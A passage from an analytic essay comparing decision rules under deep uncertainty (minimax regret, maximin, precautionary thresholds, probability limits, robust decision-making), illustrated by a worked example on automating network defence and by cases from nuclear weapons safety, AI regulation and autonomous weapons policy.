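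A decision-maker should first discard any option that another option matches or beats in every state. This removes nothing from the worked example, since each option beats every other option in at least one state. Choosing among the rest by expected value requires probabilities, and Dominitz and Manski think there is often little credible basis for them. They use election polls to show how much uncertainty an assumption can hide. In one American poll of May 2024, 54.4% of respondents supported Donald Trump, but fewer than 1.4% of the people approached had responded. Without assumptions about those who did not respond, his support could have been anywhere from 0.7% to 99.4%.

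When the evidence leaves so much open, Manski finds minimax regret attractive because maximum regret measures how far an option can fall short of the best one across the possible states. He and Dominitz do not claim that decision theory ranks minimax regret above expected value. They also warn that the option the rule selects can vary markedly with the states on the list. They want a realistic list that doesn't leave out real dangers or ignore credible information, but they admit that "realistic" is hard to define.

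Public planners have a more practical reason to like the rule. Britain's National Grid has used it, under the name "least worst regret", in its yearly review of which network projects to start. Such decisions can be worth a lot to individual firms, and a fixed procedure that needs no probabilities leaves less room to suspect favouritism. Anderson and Zachary reply that planners often replace arbitrary probabilities with an equally arbitrary choice of a few scenarios. In the worked example, the choice between the two cautious options depends on only two regrets, 90 and 50. Adding a state in which a fault under limited automation does 95 units of harm switches the choice to human approval, and no one has to estimate how likely that state is.

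### How an option nobody chooses can change the choice

Suppose the defender could also spend the year on a manual fallback, with most systems disconnected and staff working on paper. It loses 200 in a year without an attack. In a year with an attack it loses only 50, because most business has stopped anyway. A fault makes no difference, since the automated system is off. The regrets become:

| State of the world | Human approval | Limited automation | Full automation | Manual fallback |
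|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, sound system | 0 | 2 | 0 | 200 |
| Attack, sound system | 90 | 30 | 0 | 40 |
| No attack, faulty system | 0 | 50 | 10,000 | 200 |
| Attack, faulty system | 50 | 100 | 10,050 | 0 |
| **Largest regret** | **90** | **100** | **10,050** | **200** |

Adding the fallback changes the choice from limited automation to human approval, even though the defender does not choose the fallback itself. The fallback lowers the smallest loss in an attack on a faulty system from 100 to 50, which raises the regret of every other option in that row by 50. Limited automation's largest regret then rises above 90.

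Decision theorists call this *menu dependence*, meaning that the choice between two options depends on what else is available. Expected value is not menu-dependent. Adding the fallback, which has an expected loss of 170, does not change the other three expected losses.

Limited automation loses when all four options are available, but it has the smaller maximum regret when compared with each of the others alone: 50 against 60 for human approval, 30 against 9,950 for full automation, and 100 against 198 for the fallback. Anderson and Zachary construct a case in which each of three options loses to one of the others in a pairwise comparison. A person who uses minimax regret therefore has no fixed ranking of options. *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) represents such a person by a function that gives the chosen options for each possible menu of options.

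Menu dependence also makes the rule easier to manipulate. A manager who dislikes automation could propose the fallback just to bring back human approval. Anderson and Zachary, with firms competing for public projects in mind, prove that if an option is the single best one in some state, someone can make it the minimax-regret choice by adding another option with the right outcomes. Full automation is the single best option when a sound system is attacked, so the proof applies to it. But the added option would have to gain 9,990 units in that state and lose 10,100 in every other, and no real defence has results like that.

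If no option can do better than a loss of zero, nobody can bring about full automation this way, because the largest regret of human approval cannot exceed 100 and that of full automation is at least 10,000. A manipulator can only move the choice between the cautious options. This takes some precision, because the defender would stay with limited automation if the fallback lost more than 60 in a year with an attack.

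### The conditions behind the rule

Von Neumann, Morgenstern and Savage derived expected value from conditions on a person's choices, and others have derived competing rules in the same way. The mathematician John Milnor began this work for decisions without probabilities in *Games Against Nature* (Milnor, 1951). In 2011 the economist Jörg Stoye gave a set of conditions that only minimax regret satisfies.

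A person who meets Stoye's conditions keeps a form of independence in which mixing every option on the menu with the same gamble does not change the choice. They give up menu independence but keep weaker versions of it. Under one of these, a new option cannot change the choice among the old ones if, in every state, some old option is at least as good as the new one.

*Symmetry* is the condition that most sharply separates minimax regret from expected value. *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (2013) includes this condition in its account of Stoye's result. It requires, roughly, that swapping what happens in two states does not change the choice. This is reasonable for someone who has no idea which state is more likely, but not for an engineer with even weak evidence that faults are rare.

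A regret rule can avoid menu dependence only by reintroducing probabilities. Anderson and Zachary consider all rules that score an option by a continuous function of its regrets, where more regret never improves the score. They prove that, with at least three options, any such rule without menu dependence is equivalent to minimising expected cost under some set of probabilities. Supporters of minimax regret must therefore justify menu dependence or accept it.

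Savage replied that when a group is choosing, a new option may be some member's favourite, so it is reasonable for the compromise to shift. In the worked example, a member who is sure of both an attack and a fault would prefer the fallback once it exists, and would then see limited automation as 100 units worse than the best available option, up from 50.

A single defender needs a different reply, and *Maximin Safety* (Gulko and Leung, 2018) supplies part of one. Adding an option that is worse than an existing one in every state never changes the regrets of the others. The fallback changes them only because it would be the best choice in an attack on a faulty system. If the aim is to limit avoidable loss, it matters that the defender could have avoided more. Critics can answer that the fallback does not alter what human approval or limited automation would do in any state, and I think their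 argument is stronger for a defender who cares about the damage itself. A defender who still wants to use the rule can settle the list of options before anyone calculates a regret.

### Using a range of probabilities, or a test

A defender who cannot estimate *q* may still be able to bound it. One variant of the rule compares options by their largest *expected* regret over all the values of *q* the defender considers possible. With the chance of an attack at 20%, the expected regrets in the original table are 18 − 18*q* for human approval, 7.6 + 42.4*q* for limited automation and 10,000*q* for full automation. If *q* could be anything from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100, the largest values are about 18, 8 and 100, so limited automation is again the best option under the rule. Full automation is best only if the top of the range is below about 1 in 1,300, the same break-even point as before. This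 largely answers the complaint about one-in-a-billion faults, since the defender needs only a trustworthy upper limit on *q*.

Testing can help even when *q* is completely unknown. Savage objected that Wald's rule could lead a person to ignore extensive information, and Sadler (2015), in *Minimax and the value of information*, notes that Parmigiani suggested in 1992 that minimax regret has the same flaw. That flaw does not appear in the worked example. Suppose a sound system always passes a test and a faulty one passes with probability *m*. If the defender adopts limited automation after a pass and human approval after a failure, the largest expected regret falls from 50 to 30, provided the test catches at least 40% of faults. Full automation after a pass has a largest expected regret of 10,000*m*, so it is better only if the test misses fewer than 3 faults in 1,000. The defender can estimate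 *m* by planting known faults and counting how many the test finds, although real faults may be harder to find than planted ones.

People may not stick to such a plan once the results arrive. Lim and Park (2026), in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, give the example of a drug regulator that publishes an approval rule and then rejects a drug whose trial data satisfy it. They judge whether a minimax plan will still seem sensible later by looking for its *least favourable prior*, a set of probabilities under which the plan also minimises expected loss.

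For the original three options, this requires letting the defender choose by lottery. The best lottery gives human approval a 2 in 11 chance and limited automation a 9 in 11 chance, which lowers the largest expected regret from 50 to about 41. Under the matching prior, the chance of a faulty system is 6 in 11, or about 55%, far above either team's estimate. Lim and Park stress that such a prior depends on the options available and need not represent anyone's beliefs. Without lotteries, such a prior may not exist; Anderson and Zachary give a case with three options in which no probabilities would justify the minimax-regret choice. Friedman's claim that people act as if they assigned probabilities therefore fails for some people who use this rule.

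### Losses with no upper limit

In the table, a fault under full automation causes a harm of 10,000. If that harm had no upper limit, the regret from full automation would have none either, and the defender would prefer any option whose regret is limited. Making faults rarer would not change this, but a hard limit on what the system can do would make the largest regret finite again.

The rule cannot rank the options if losses from attacks have no upper limit either. Suppose an attack could do any amount of damage under human approval or limited automation, and full automation would stop it if the system were sound. All three options then have unlimited regret. The rule can handle unlimited losses only when they are the same under every option, because the subtraction then removes them. There must also be a limit on how well an option can do. The 2012 version of *Weighted Sets of Probabilities*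 assumes one for every menu, since regret could otherwise be infinite. The worked example meets that condition because the best any option can do is lose nothing.

A defender can restore a ranking by capping the losses, perhaps at the total value of everything the network supports, but the choice may then depend on the caps. If the only options are human approval and full automation, and full automation still loses 10 units in an attack on a sound system, the defender automates when the cap on attack damage exceeds the cap on fault damage by more than 10 units. Two analysts who disagree slightly about the worst imaginable attack could therefore reach opposite decisions, even if they agree that both extremes are very unlikely.

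## Precautionary rules: ruling out options that could end in catastrophe

Both expected value and minimax regret can allow a defender to accept a chance of disaster if the threat from attackers is great enough. Precautionary rules are meant to prevent that trade, or at least make it harder. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives an often-quoted example, Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Under that principle, where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage to the environment, states may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures.

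That wording means a government shouldn't wait for proof, but it doesn't help a defender choose among three options. A defender can use a more exact rule, which might compare only the options' worst outcomes, exclude any option that could cause a loss above some threshold, or limit the probability of an accident. These rules give different results in the worked example.

### Maximin

Under the *maximin* rule, the defender chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcome for all three options is an attack on a faulty system, which causes a loss of 100 under human approval, 150 under limited automation and 10,100 under full automation. The defender therefore keeps human approval.

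A greater threat does not change this choice. In the example, a faulty system gives no protection, so if an attack causes a loss of *A* under human approval, the worst losses of the three options are *A*, *A* + 50 and *A* + 10,000. Even if *A* is a million, the defender rejects limited automation to avoid losing another 50 units in a year when they lose a million anyway.

Maximin's choice also depends on how much protection a faulty system keeps. If it kept all its protection, the worst loss under limited automation would be 90, and maximin would select limited automation, although the expected losses would hardly change.

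The political philosopher John Rawls, who made maximin famous, thought it suitable only when the decision-maker has no reliable probabilities, cares little about gains beyond the minimum that maximin guarantees, and could hardly accept some outcomes of the other options. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, recounts how Stephen Gardiner built a precautionary principle on these conditions in 2006, adding that the feared outcome must be realistic.

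He illustrates the idea with a choice between two gambles. In the first, you receive $100 or get shot. In the second, you receive $50 or a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the probabilities, the second is more sensible, because an extra $50 is not worth the chance of getting shot.

Gardiner's conditions fit the choice between full and limited automation fairly well, because the chance of a fault is in dispute, the extra protection is worth at most 30 units, and a loss of 10,000 may be unacceptable. The conditions are a poor fit for the choice between limited automation and human approval, since limited automation saves 60 units when a sound system is attacked and its worst outcome is only 50 units worse than that of human approval. A defender who follows Gardiner would therefore reject full automation but have no reason to insist on human approval.

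### The argument over maximin in AI regulation

Some writers want governments to regulate AI by maximin, which means choosing the policy with the best worst-case outcome. Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, thinks policymakers should use this rule when a new technology brings a nontrivial but uncertain risk of catastrophe. Critics say that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too unreliable to justify regulation. He replies that governments have long acted on dangers they could not quantify, such as pandemics and climate change. Waiting for precise figures could mean acting too late.

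Tokson also argues that people can estimate the risk by multiplying the chance that someone builds an AI more capable than humans, the chance that its goals conflict with ours and the chance that it then destroys us. This answers the critics, but it weakens the case for maximin, which is most plausible when nobody has usable probabilities. If the chance of extinction is anywhere near 10%, the figure he says many experts give, expected value would also favour strict regulation.

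Sunstein is more doubtful about maximin, although he accepts that people sometimes face *Knightian uncertainty*, a kind of deep uncertainty in which they can list the possible outcomes but cannot give them probabilities. He thinks critics of Rawls were wrong to say that only a person with infinite aversion to risk would use maximin, because their argument assumes probabilities that people facing Knightian uncertainty do not have. He also rejects Milton Friedman's claim that people's choices reveal probabilities for everything. An observer could infer probabilities from the choices Sunstein's two Labradors make about cars and strangers, but this does not mean that the dogs know the odds.

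His main worry is how much people give up to avoid the worst case. If they give up almost nothing, maximin is sound but trivial, since nearly any rule would recommend the same thing. If they give up a lot, maximin can be foolish. For example, it would ban a new technology that might bring $2 billion a year in net benefits or a net loss of $10 million, if nobody knew the probabilities. A society that faces many uncertain catastrophes could also spend everything on preventing one or two of them and have nothing left for harms that are almost certain.

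Sunstein therefore recommends a rough comparison, without probabilities, between how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives and what the decision-maker would lose by avoiding it. Maximin makes most sense when the worst case is far worse and avoiding it means losing little. He also thinks complete ignorance is rare, since regulators can often say that a probability lies between, for example, 1% and 5%. In the hardest cases, he still considers strong protective measures reasonable, even if people end up taking too many precautions.

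### A threshold for catastrophe

Maximin lets even small differences between worst cases decide the choice. A defender can avoid this by defining which losses count as catastrophic. For example, the defender could exclude any option that could lose more than 1,000 units, then choose the remaining option with the smallest expected loss. This rule excludes full automation. Limited automation is better than human approval while *q* is below about 17%, the same break-even point as before.

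This rule differs from expected value only when *q* is below about 1 in 1,300, where full automation would have had the lowest expected loss. The threshold then adds at most 7.6 units a year to the expected loss. A defender can think of accepting that extra loss as insurance against being badly wrong about *q*. Maximin keeps human approval, which adds another 10.4 units a year if faults are very rare.

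In the example, any threshold from 150 up to just under 10,000 leads to the same result. With a threshold of 120, limited automation would fail too, because an attack on a faulty system loses 150. The exact figure is a matter of judgement, and it is odd that a loss of 1,001 rules out an option when a loss of 999 does not. But a threshold gives engineers a target. If they could cap the damage from a fault at 900, full automation would pass, since its worst loss would be 1,000. It would then have the lowest expected loss for any *q* below about 1 in 113. The threshold also works if a loss has no upper limit, which several other rules cannot handle.

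### Limits on the probability of an accident

When every option could end in catastrophe, a regulator may limit the probability of catastrophe instead of ruling options out. In March 1968 Carl Walske, who chaired the Military Liaison Committee, sent the Atomic Energy Commission new limits on the probability that an American nuclear weapon would detonate by accident. In normal storage and operation, before the weapon receives the signal that prepares it for use, the probability that component failures cause a nuclear explosion must not exceed 1 in a billion over the weapon's lifetime. In an abnormal environment, such as a burning aircraft, the limit is 1 in a million.

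The period a risk limit covers matters as much as the figure. Before Walske's letter, it was unclear whether a risk of 1 in a million applied to each year or to a weapon's whole life. The United States had about 30,000 weapons. If each had a lifetime risk of 1 in a million, and their failures were independent, the chance of at least one accidental explosion would be about 3% over the stockpile's lifetime. If that were the annual risk, the chance would be about 3% every year. Under Walske's limit of 1 in a billion, the chance would be about 3 in 100,000 over the stockpile's lifetime.

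Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, raises the same problem for AI. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had said he would accept a risk of up to 2% that AI development leads to human extinction. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each new model separately, because at 2% per release, the cumulative chance of extinction would pass 50% by the 35th release.

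Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, argues that precautionary rules do not settle how many decisions to judge together. Suppose a regulator forbids any automated defence with more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of a catastrophic fault in a year. A hundred networks could each install a system with a 1 in 2,000 chance, and all would comply. If the faults were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year would be nearly 5%, which may be unacceptable. Vredenburgh thinks politicians are likely to judge such systems one at a time, as they have with decisions that affect climate change.

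A limit on probability also requires someone to show that a system meets it. A defender comparing expected losses needs to know whether *q* is below 1 in 1,300, but one who adopts a limit of 1 in a million has to show that *q* meets a limit almost 800 times as strict. According to *Nuclear weapon safety*, a later review, the United States would have to modify or retire most of its stockpile to meet the safety criteria for modern weapons. For some weapons, the country lacked the data for a credible analysis. The 1968 limits were still useful because they led engineers to develop Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety, a set of safer designs that they could add to older weapons.

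### Maximin with a range of probabilities

A defender who can narrow *q* to a range, but not to a single estimate, can use *maxmin expected utility*, a rule that Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler published in 1989. The defender calculates each option's highest expected loss across that range and chooses the option for which this figure is lowest.

If *q* could be anything from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100 and the chance of an attack is 20%, the worst expected losses are 20 for human approval, 10.2 for limited automation and 102 for full automation, so limited automation is best. If the defender allows any value of *q* from 0 to 1, the figures become 20, 70 and 10,020, and human approval is best. If the defender also allows any probability of an attack, the figures are 100, 150 and 10,100, the same as under maximin. Stewart (2024) explains in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* that the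 rule matches ordinary maximin when every probability is possible and expected value when only one is.

The rule allows the common preference for betting on the urn with known proportions of red and blue balls, which Savage's conditions rule out. A person betting on either colour from the urn with unknown proportions considers that it may hold few balls of that colour.

In the worked example, though, the rule is the same as using expected value with the highest *q* in the range. A single expert who puts the chance of a fault at 20% can move the defender back to human approval, however many others disagree. The dispute is then about whose estimates belong in the range rather than the value of *q*.

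### When losing to the adversary is also a catastrophe

In the example so far, only full automation could cause a loss above 1,000. But an attack on a power grid or a nuclear command system could also be catastrophic, and a slow defence might fail to stop it. Suppose attacks now do 50 times as much damage when the system is sound, and nothing else changes.

| State of the world | Human approval | Limited automation | Full automation |
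|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, sound system | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Attack, sound system | 5,000 | 2,000 | 500 |
| No attack, faulty system | 0 | 50 | 10,000 |
| Attack, faulty system | 5,000 | 5,050 | 15,000 |

Every option can now lose more than 1,000, so the threshold excludes all of them, whether the defender automates or not. That a precautionary rule can forbid every option is a standard objection to such rules. It applies here whenever the attack loss under human approval is above 1,000, because an attack on a faulty system would do at least as much damage under the other two options. Maximin still selects human approval, but only because its worst loss, 5,000, is slightly less than 5,050.

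The defender could choose the option that makes a catastrophe least likely. Under human approval and limited automation, the chance of losing more than 1,000 is 20%, the chance of an attack. Under full automation it is *q*. If *q* is below 20%, this rule selects full automation, the option that the threshold was supposed to exclude. But this rule does not account for the size of the catastrophe. A fault does more damage than an attack, so full automation has the lowest expected loss only when *q* is below about 1 in 34.

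In 2002 the philosopher Neil Manson criticised a simple form of precaution, which forbids any activity that could end in catastrophe. He argued that this rule would also forbid the precaution itself, because someone can always imagine how that might end in catastrophe too. He compared the argument to Pascal's wager, in which a tiny chance of infinite reward is supposed to justify belief in God. The wager faces a similar problem, because God might punish people who believe for that reason.

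Manson divides any precautionary principle into three parts: how bad the harm must be, how much evidence must link the activity to the harm (the *knowledge condition*), and what people should then do. His analysis suggests that a stricter knowledge condition could settle some cases by excluding dangers that someone has merely imagined. If a defender has watched an enemy probe the network for months, but nobody can describe how the automated system would cause a disaster, precaution supports automation. This works less well when there is evidence for both dangers, and after the CrowdStrike outage and the Patriot shoot-downs, a defender can't dismiss self-inflicted failure as imaginary.

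Daniel Steel replies in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015) that precautions must be *proportional*. A version of the principle that recommends a precaution must not also forbid it. Among the precautions that pass this test, people should prefer the less costly ones. In the table above, a threshold of 1,000 fails the test, so the defender has to adjust the threshold.

The defender can do so in more than one way. If the defender raises the threshold to 6,000, the rule excludes only full automation. Of the remaining two options, limited automation has the lower expected loss unless *q* is above about 92%. If the defender keeps the threshold at 1,000 but excludes only options with more than a 5% chance of exceeding it, the rule excludes human approval and limited automation, and allows full automation as long as *q* is at most 5%. Both versions are consistent, but they recommend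 different options. Proportionality keeps the precautionary rule from excluding every option, but the defender still has to decide whether the size of a catastrophe or its probability matters more.

### Peterson's incoherence result

In 2006 Martin Peterson argued that the precautionary principle is incoherent, meaning that precise versions of it contradict other reasonable conditions on choice. Stewart restates Peterson's two main results and proves more general ones.

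Under one version of the principle, people should prefer the option less likely to end in catastrophe, and treat two options as equally good if they are equally likely to do so. Suppose two systems each have a 2% chance of catastrophe. The first has a 1.5% chance of losing 10,000 and a 0.5% chance of losing 20,000. The second has a 0.5% chance of losing 10,000 and a 1.5% chance of losing 20,000. Under this version they are equally good, but anyone who wants worse outcomes to be less likely prefers the first. A supporter of precaution can avoid this problem by dropping the requirement to treat the systems as equal, and Stewart accepts that some would.

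Peterson's second result is harder to avoid. It concerns a weaker principle, under which people reject an option only if it is sufficiently more likely than the alternative to end in an equally bad catastrophe and the probabilities are not negligible. This principle conflicts with the idea that a better chance of good outcomes can sometimes make up for a greater chance of catastrophe. Suppose *q* is 1 in 10,000 and the defender does not consider that negligible. Full automation has an expected loss of about 3, compared with about 9.6 for limited automation. A defender who accepts trade-offs may therefore choose full automation, but one who rejects any real increase in the chance of catastrophe may not.

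Thomas Boyer-Kassem replied that Peterson assumes people can compare catastrophes with ordinary outcomes, which supporters of precaution often deny. Steel objected that it is arbitrary to pick an exact gain that would offset a greater chance of catastrophe. Stewart shows that the conflict arises without either assumption. One pair of options is enough, if a person may accept the one that is sufficiently more likely to end in catastrophe.

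A supporter of precaution can still deny that any such pair exists. That position is consistent, so "incoherent" is too strong a word, but it means refusing every substantial increase in the chance of catastrophe, whatever people would gain. Peterson and Stewart show that a person cannot apply strict precaution and ordinary trade-offs to the same choice, which leaves the option of applying one before the other.

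Stewart describes a method, which he traces to Isaac Levi, that considers trade-offs first. The defender keeps every option that has the lowest expected loss for at least one probability in the range, then uses maxmin expected utility to choose among those. Paul Bartha and colleagues put avoiding catastrophe first and consider expected value afterwards. If *q* lies between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 100, a defender using either method would choose limited automation. But if better evidence reduced the top of the range to 1 in 10,000, only full automation would pass Levi's first step, while a defender following Bartha and colleagues would still reject it. The order matters most when there is good evidence that the system is safe but no proof that it cannot fail.

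### Whether self-caused harm deserves a stricter limit

Many people would set a stricter limit on harm from a defender's own system than on harm from attacks, partly because the people the system endangers may not have agreed to the risk. Häggström imagines a taxi driver who wants to jump an opening drawbridge to save five minutes, despite a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. The driver at least asks his passengers, whereas AI companies have not asked the people their models might endanger.

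Häggström admits that informed consent, as doctors use the term, is hard to apply to technologies that affect everyone. Giving each person a veto would block every large project, but without one some people bear the risk against their will. He wants democratic consent instead, and he thinks developers should have to show that the risk is small before they release a model.

Lack of consent does not by itself justify a stricter limit on automation, because the victims of a slow defence did not consent to the delay either. Hospital patients who would suffer from either an attack or a fault in the defence have reason to want whichever option makes them safer overall. Lack of consent is a stronger argument when the people who bear the risk of a fault gain nothing from the protection. The people on the Iranian airliner that the USS Vincennes shot down gained no safety from the ship's ability to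 defend itself. A defender who can pass losses on to outsiders will tend to expose them to too much risk, and a strict limit helps to correct that.

Another reason is that the owner of an automated system can test it, cap its powers or release updates in stages, but can't order an enemy to attack less often. A limit on faults therefore gives engineers a target, as the nuclear limits did. This supports strict standards more strongly while a system is being designed than when the defender chooses how much to automate. Suppose the limit is 1 in 10,000, the finished system has a *q* of 1 in 5,000 and nobody can improve it this year. The defender then has to use limited automation, with an expected loss of 9.6, even though full automation would have an expected loss of 4.

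### A proposed five-second minimum

In April 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, proposed a legal minimum of human involvement in the use of lethal weapons. It wants Congress to require that a person have at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon attacks. Commanders could waive the rule if they notified Congress, and defensive systems that must respond without delay would be exempt. ARI also wants developers to document a system's training data, known failures and unsuitable uses before the Pentagon buys it.

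The proposal is precautionary because it requires those who want to remove the human decision to justify doing so. ARI's main concern is that modern AI systems learn from data rather than follow rules engineers wrote. They can fail without warning in unfamiliar conditions, and an enemy can deliberately create such conditions. ARI also argues that people who merely supervise a fast system tend to approve whatever it recommends.

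ARI chose five seconds partly because of research on how quickly people understand a situation, including a laboratory study of drivers in automated cars. It reports that people understand very little in under about three seconds and gain little from waiting beyond about seven. But how quickly drivers judge traffic may be a poor guide to how quickly soldiers can judge a radar track. ARI also observes that the operator in the first Patriot shoot-down of 2003 had less than ten seconds and could not exercise real control, so it is doubtful that five seconds would be enough. ARI calls five seconds a bare minimum that would work only with good training and clear displays.

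ARI itself makes much of the case for autonomy. AI can sort through more sensor data than any human team, and the side that decides faster has an advantage. An autonomous weapon can also continue its mission after an enemy jams its communications, when no person could approve an attack. A required delay would make the weapon useless then, unless a commander had already waived the rule. Pentagon leaders consider slow adoption the greater danger, and their January 2026 strategy calls for AI adoption at "wartime speed".

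The exemption for time-critical defences answers part of this objection, but it also excludes many of the systems for which choosing between speed and control is hardest. A missile defence like Aegis or Patriot could still fire automatically in a large raid. The proposal would not cover most network defences either, since they are not lethal weapons.

In the worked example, suppose that adding a short pause before each drastic action under full automation raises the loss from an attack on a sound system from 10 to 20, but lets the operator catch half of all faults before they do any harm. Full automation with the pause then has an expected loss of 4 + 5,016*q*, and is the best of the four options when *q* is between about 1 in 2,500 and 1 in 890. If the operator catches only 1 fault in 100, the pause improves on plain full automation only when *q* is above about 2%, and by then limited automation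 is far better. Exercises with planted faults could measure how many faults operators catch in five seconds.

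## Robust decision-making: options that hold up across many futures

The rules so far choose from a fixed list of options. In *robust decision-making*, a method meant for deep uncertainty, analysts test options against many possible futures, find the conditions in which each one fails, and use those findings to design better options.

Robust decision-making comes from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, and grew out of a dispute there about computer models of war. After Argentina seized the Falkland Islands in April 1982 and Britain sent a task force, sceptics at RAND challenged the modellers to predict the coming war. The modellers declined, saying that their models gave insight rather than predictions, and the sceptics wondered what such insight was worth. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes answered in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003) that even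 if a model can't predict the future, analysts can use it to work out what follows from many assumptions and see which plans still succeed.

### The steps

Popper (2022) explains in *Designing a Robust Decision–Based National Security Policy Process* that an analysis starts by listing the uncertainties outside the planners' control, the actions available, the relationships that connect actions to results, and the measures of success. An uncertainty for one group may be something another group can act on. A network defender can't control how often a hostile state attacks, for example, but a diplomat may be able to influence it.

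The analysts then simulate each option in each future, where a future is one combination of assumptions. They often spread the futures evenly over the plausible ranges of those assumptions instead of sampling them by probability. They can also include rival theories of how the system works, so people who disagree don't have to agree on a theory first.

Next, software searches the results for conditions common to an option's failures. The planners compare the options, often by regret, and revise the weak ones. RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* describes a cycle that continues until the decision-makers settle on a robust strategy, one that does well compared with the alternatives in a wide range of futures, even if it is the best option in only a few of them.

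The model doesn't have to be a computer program. Popper thinks diplomats already argue from models they have never written down. Analysts could ask them to state explicitly what they think causes what, and test those statements in the same way.

### Twenty-four futures for the defender

In the worked example, the two uncertainties are the chance of an attack, written *p*, and the chance of a fault, *q*. Let *p* be 1%, 5%, 20% or 50%, and let *q* be one in a million, 100,000, 10,000, 1,000, 100 or 10. The combinations make 24 futures. Each is a pair of probabilities, so the defender can still calculate expected losses within it:

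- human approval: 100*p*
- limited automation: 2 + 38*p* + (48 + 62*p*) × *q*
- full automation: 10*p* + (10,000 + 90*p*) × *q*

Suppose the defender can accept an expected loss of up to 25 a year.

| Option | Futures in which it meets the limit | Futures in which it has the lowest expected loss | Largest expected loss | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human approval | 18 | 5 | 50 | *p* above 25% |
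| Limited automation | 23 | 7 | 29 | only if *p* is above 41% and *q* above 5% |
| Full automation | 16 | 12 | 1,010 | *q* above about 1 in 400 (1 in 500 if *p* is 50%) |

Full automation has the lowest expected loss in half the futures, but it meets the limit in the fewest and misses it by much more than any other option does. Limited automation misses the limit only when *p* is 50% and *q* is 1 in 10, and then only by about 4 units.

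The defender can also use the formulas to find which beliefs would justify choosing one option over another. If *q* is negligible, limited automation beats human approval once the probability of an attack exceeds about 3%, although full automation then beats both. If *q* is 1 in 10, limited automation beats human approval only above about 12%. Popper thinks planners can use statements like these more easily than a forecast, because they can discuss which side of the threshold they are on.

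The defender can use the last column of the table to look for new options. Human approval fails because a slow response to an attack leads to such a large loss, so the defender could try to reduce that loss. Suppose offline backups and spare machines cost 5 units a year and cut the loss from an attack under human approval from 100 to 30. The expected loss is then 5 + 30*p*, which is at most 20 in the 24 futures. Human approval with these preparations therefore meets the limit in all of them, and would still do so if the preparations cost 10 units a year.

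An analyst working from a single best estimate would probably reject this option. Its expected loss is 11 when *p* is 20% and *q* is 1 in 1,000, compared with 9.7 for limited automation. It has the lowest expected loss of the four options in only three futures. Popper gives a similar hypothetical case, in which a hybrid of two plans is second best across most of the odds he considers. A planner looking for the best option would probably not consider the hybrid, but it never does very badly.

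### A test on munitions

An air force has to buy bombs and missiles before it knows which wars it will fight. Lempert, Warren and colleagues (2016), in *Defense Resource Planning Under Uncertainty*, applied robust decision-making to this problem for the US Department of Defense. They combined a fast model that assigns weapons to targets with a program that generates plausible twenty-year series of military campaigns. They tested alternative mixes of air-launched munitions against many thousands of these series and looked for the scenarios in which a strategy did badly. They then examined how one strategy, Big+Deter-Mixed, performed in a moderate and an extreme scenario.

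They identified a strategy that was robust over a wide range of futures. Its success depended on the rules for replacing weapons after each campaign as well as on the types of weapon in the stockpile. A study of the best stockpile for a single war could easily miss this, since restocking matters only if another war follows. The counterpart in an automated defence would be the rules for widening or withdrawing the system's permissions after an incident.

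The study was a proof of concept, so it is evidence that analysts can use the method on a defence problem, but not that planners who use it make better decisions. Six years later, Popper wrote that American national security still had no complete example of such a process.

### Reducing the need for speed

Because the defender has backups, a slow response does less damage. Natalie Montoya and R. Scott Kemp, nuclear researchers at MIT, make a similar argument about American land-based missiles in War on the Rocks' *Launch Under Attack*. The United States keeps the option of launching these missiles before an incoming attack can destroy them. The president would have at most 20 minutes to decide, and possibly no time if a Russian submarine fired from nearby. Montoya and Kemp calculated how many missiles would survive if the president waited.

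The simulations covered four Russian attacks on the 400 American missile silos. The first three attacks used one, two and three warheads per silo, and the fourth used every ballistic missile Russia has deployed. Each simulation ran 10,000 times and assumed that every Russian missile worked and that no explosion disrupted the other incoming warheads. About 205 American missiles survived the smallest attack and about 102 survived the largest, give or take nine.

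Montoya and Kemp think 102 surviving missiles would be enough. If the United States launched all 400 missiles on warning, it would need about 300 to cover Russia's silos and its missile, bomber and submarine bases, leaving about 100 for everything else. After an all-out attack, Russia would already have fired its missiles, so the United States would have little reason to strike the silos and bases. The surviving missiles could cover the remaining targets. The United States would also have about 1,000 warheads on submarines and hundreds more for its bombers. Montoya and Kemp conclude that the option to launch on warning adds nothing to deterrence but creates a risk of starting a war over a false alarm.

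Their assumptions about Russian reliability make the result stronger, because real missiles would do less damage. But the margin of nine reflects only chance variation between runs, not possible errors in the assumed accuracy of Russian missiles or strength of the silos. The simulations also cover the missiles but not the commanders and communication links needed to retaliate, which Paté‐Cornell and Neu included. A full robust decision-making study would vary all of these and look for combinations in which waiting fails.

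RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller (2026) apply the idea of buying time to the competition between the United States and China over artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that is at least as good as people at a fairly wide range of tasks and can improve itself with little human help. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, they argue that the United States should put avoiding disaster ahead of winning a race. They would make the country's AI ecosystem more resilient and develop ways to counter an opponent's AI-enabled forces, without trying to slow AI down.

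In nuclear strategy, "rideout" meant being resilient enough not to have to respond at once. In the RAND podcast *AGI Rideout* (2026), Mueller says that in the 1950s many people feared a surprise attack that would disarm their side. By the late 1960s both superpowers had forces that could survive a first strike, and crises became less intense. Frelinger adds that leaders could then make a mistake without it being fatal.

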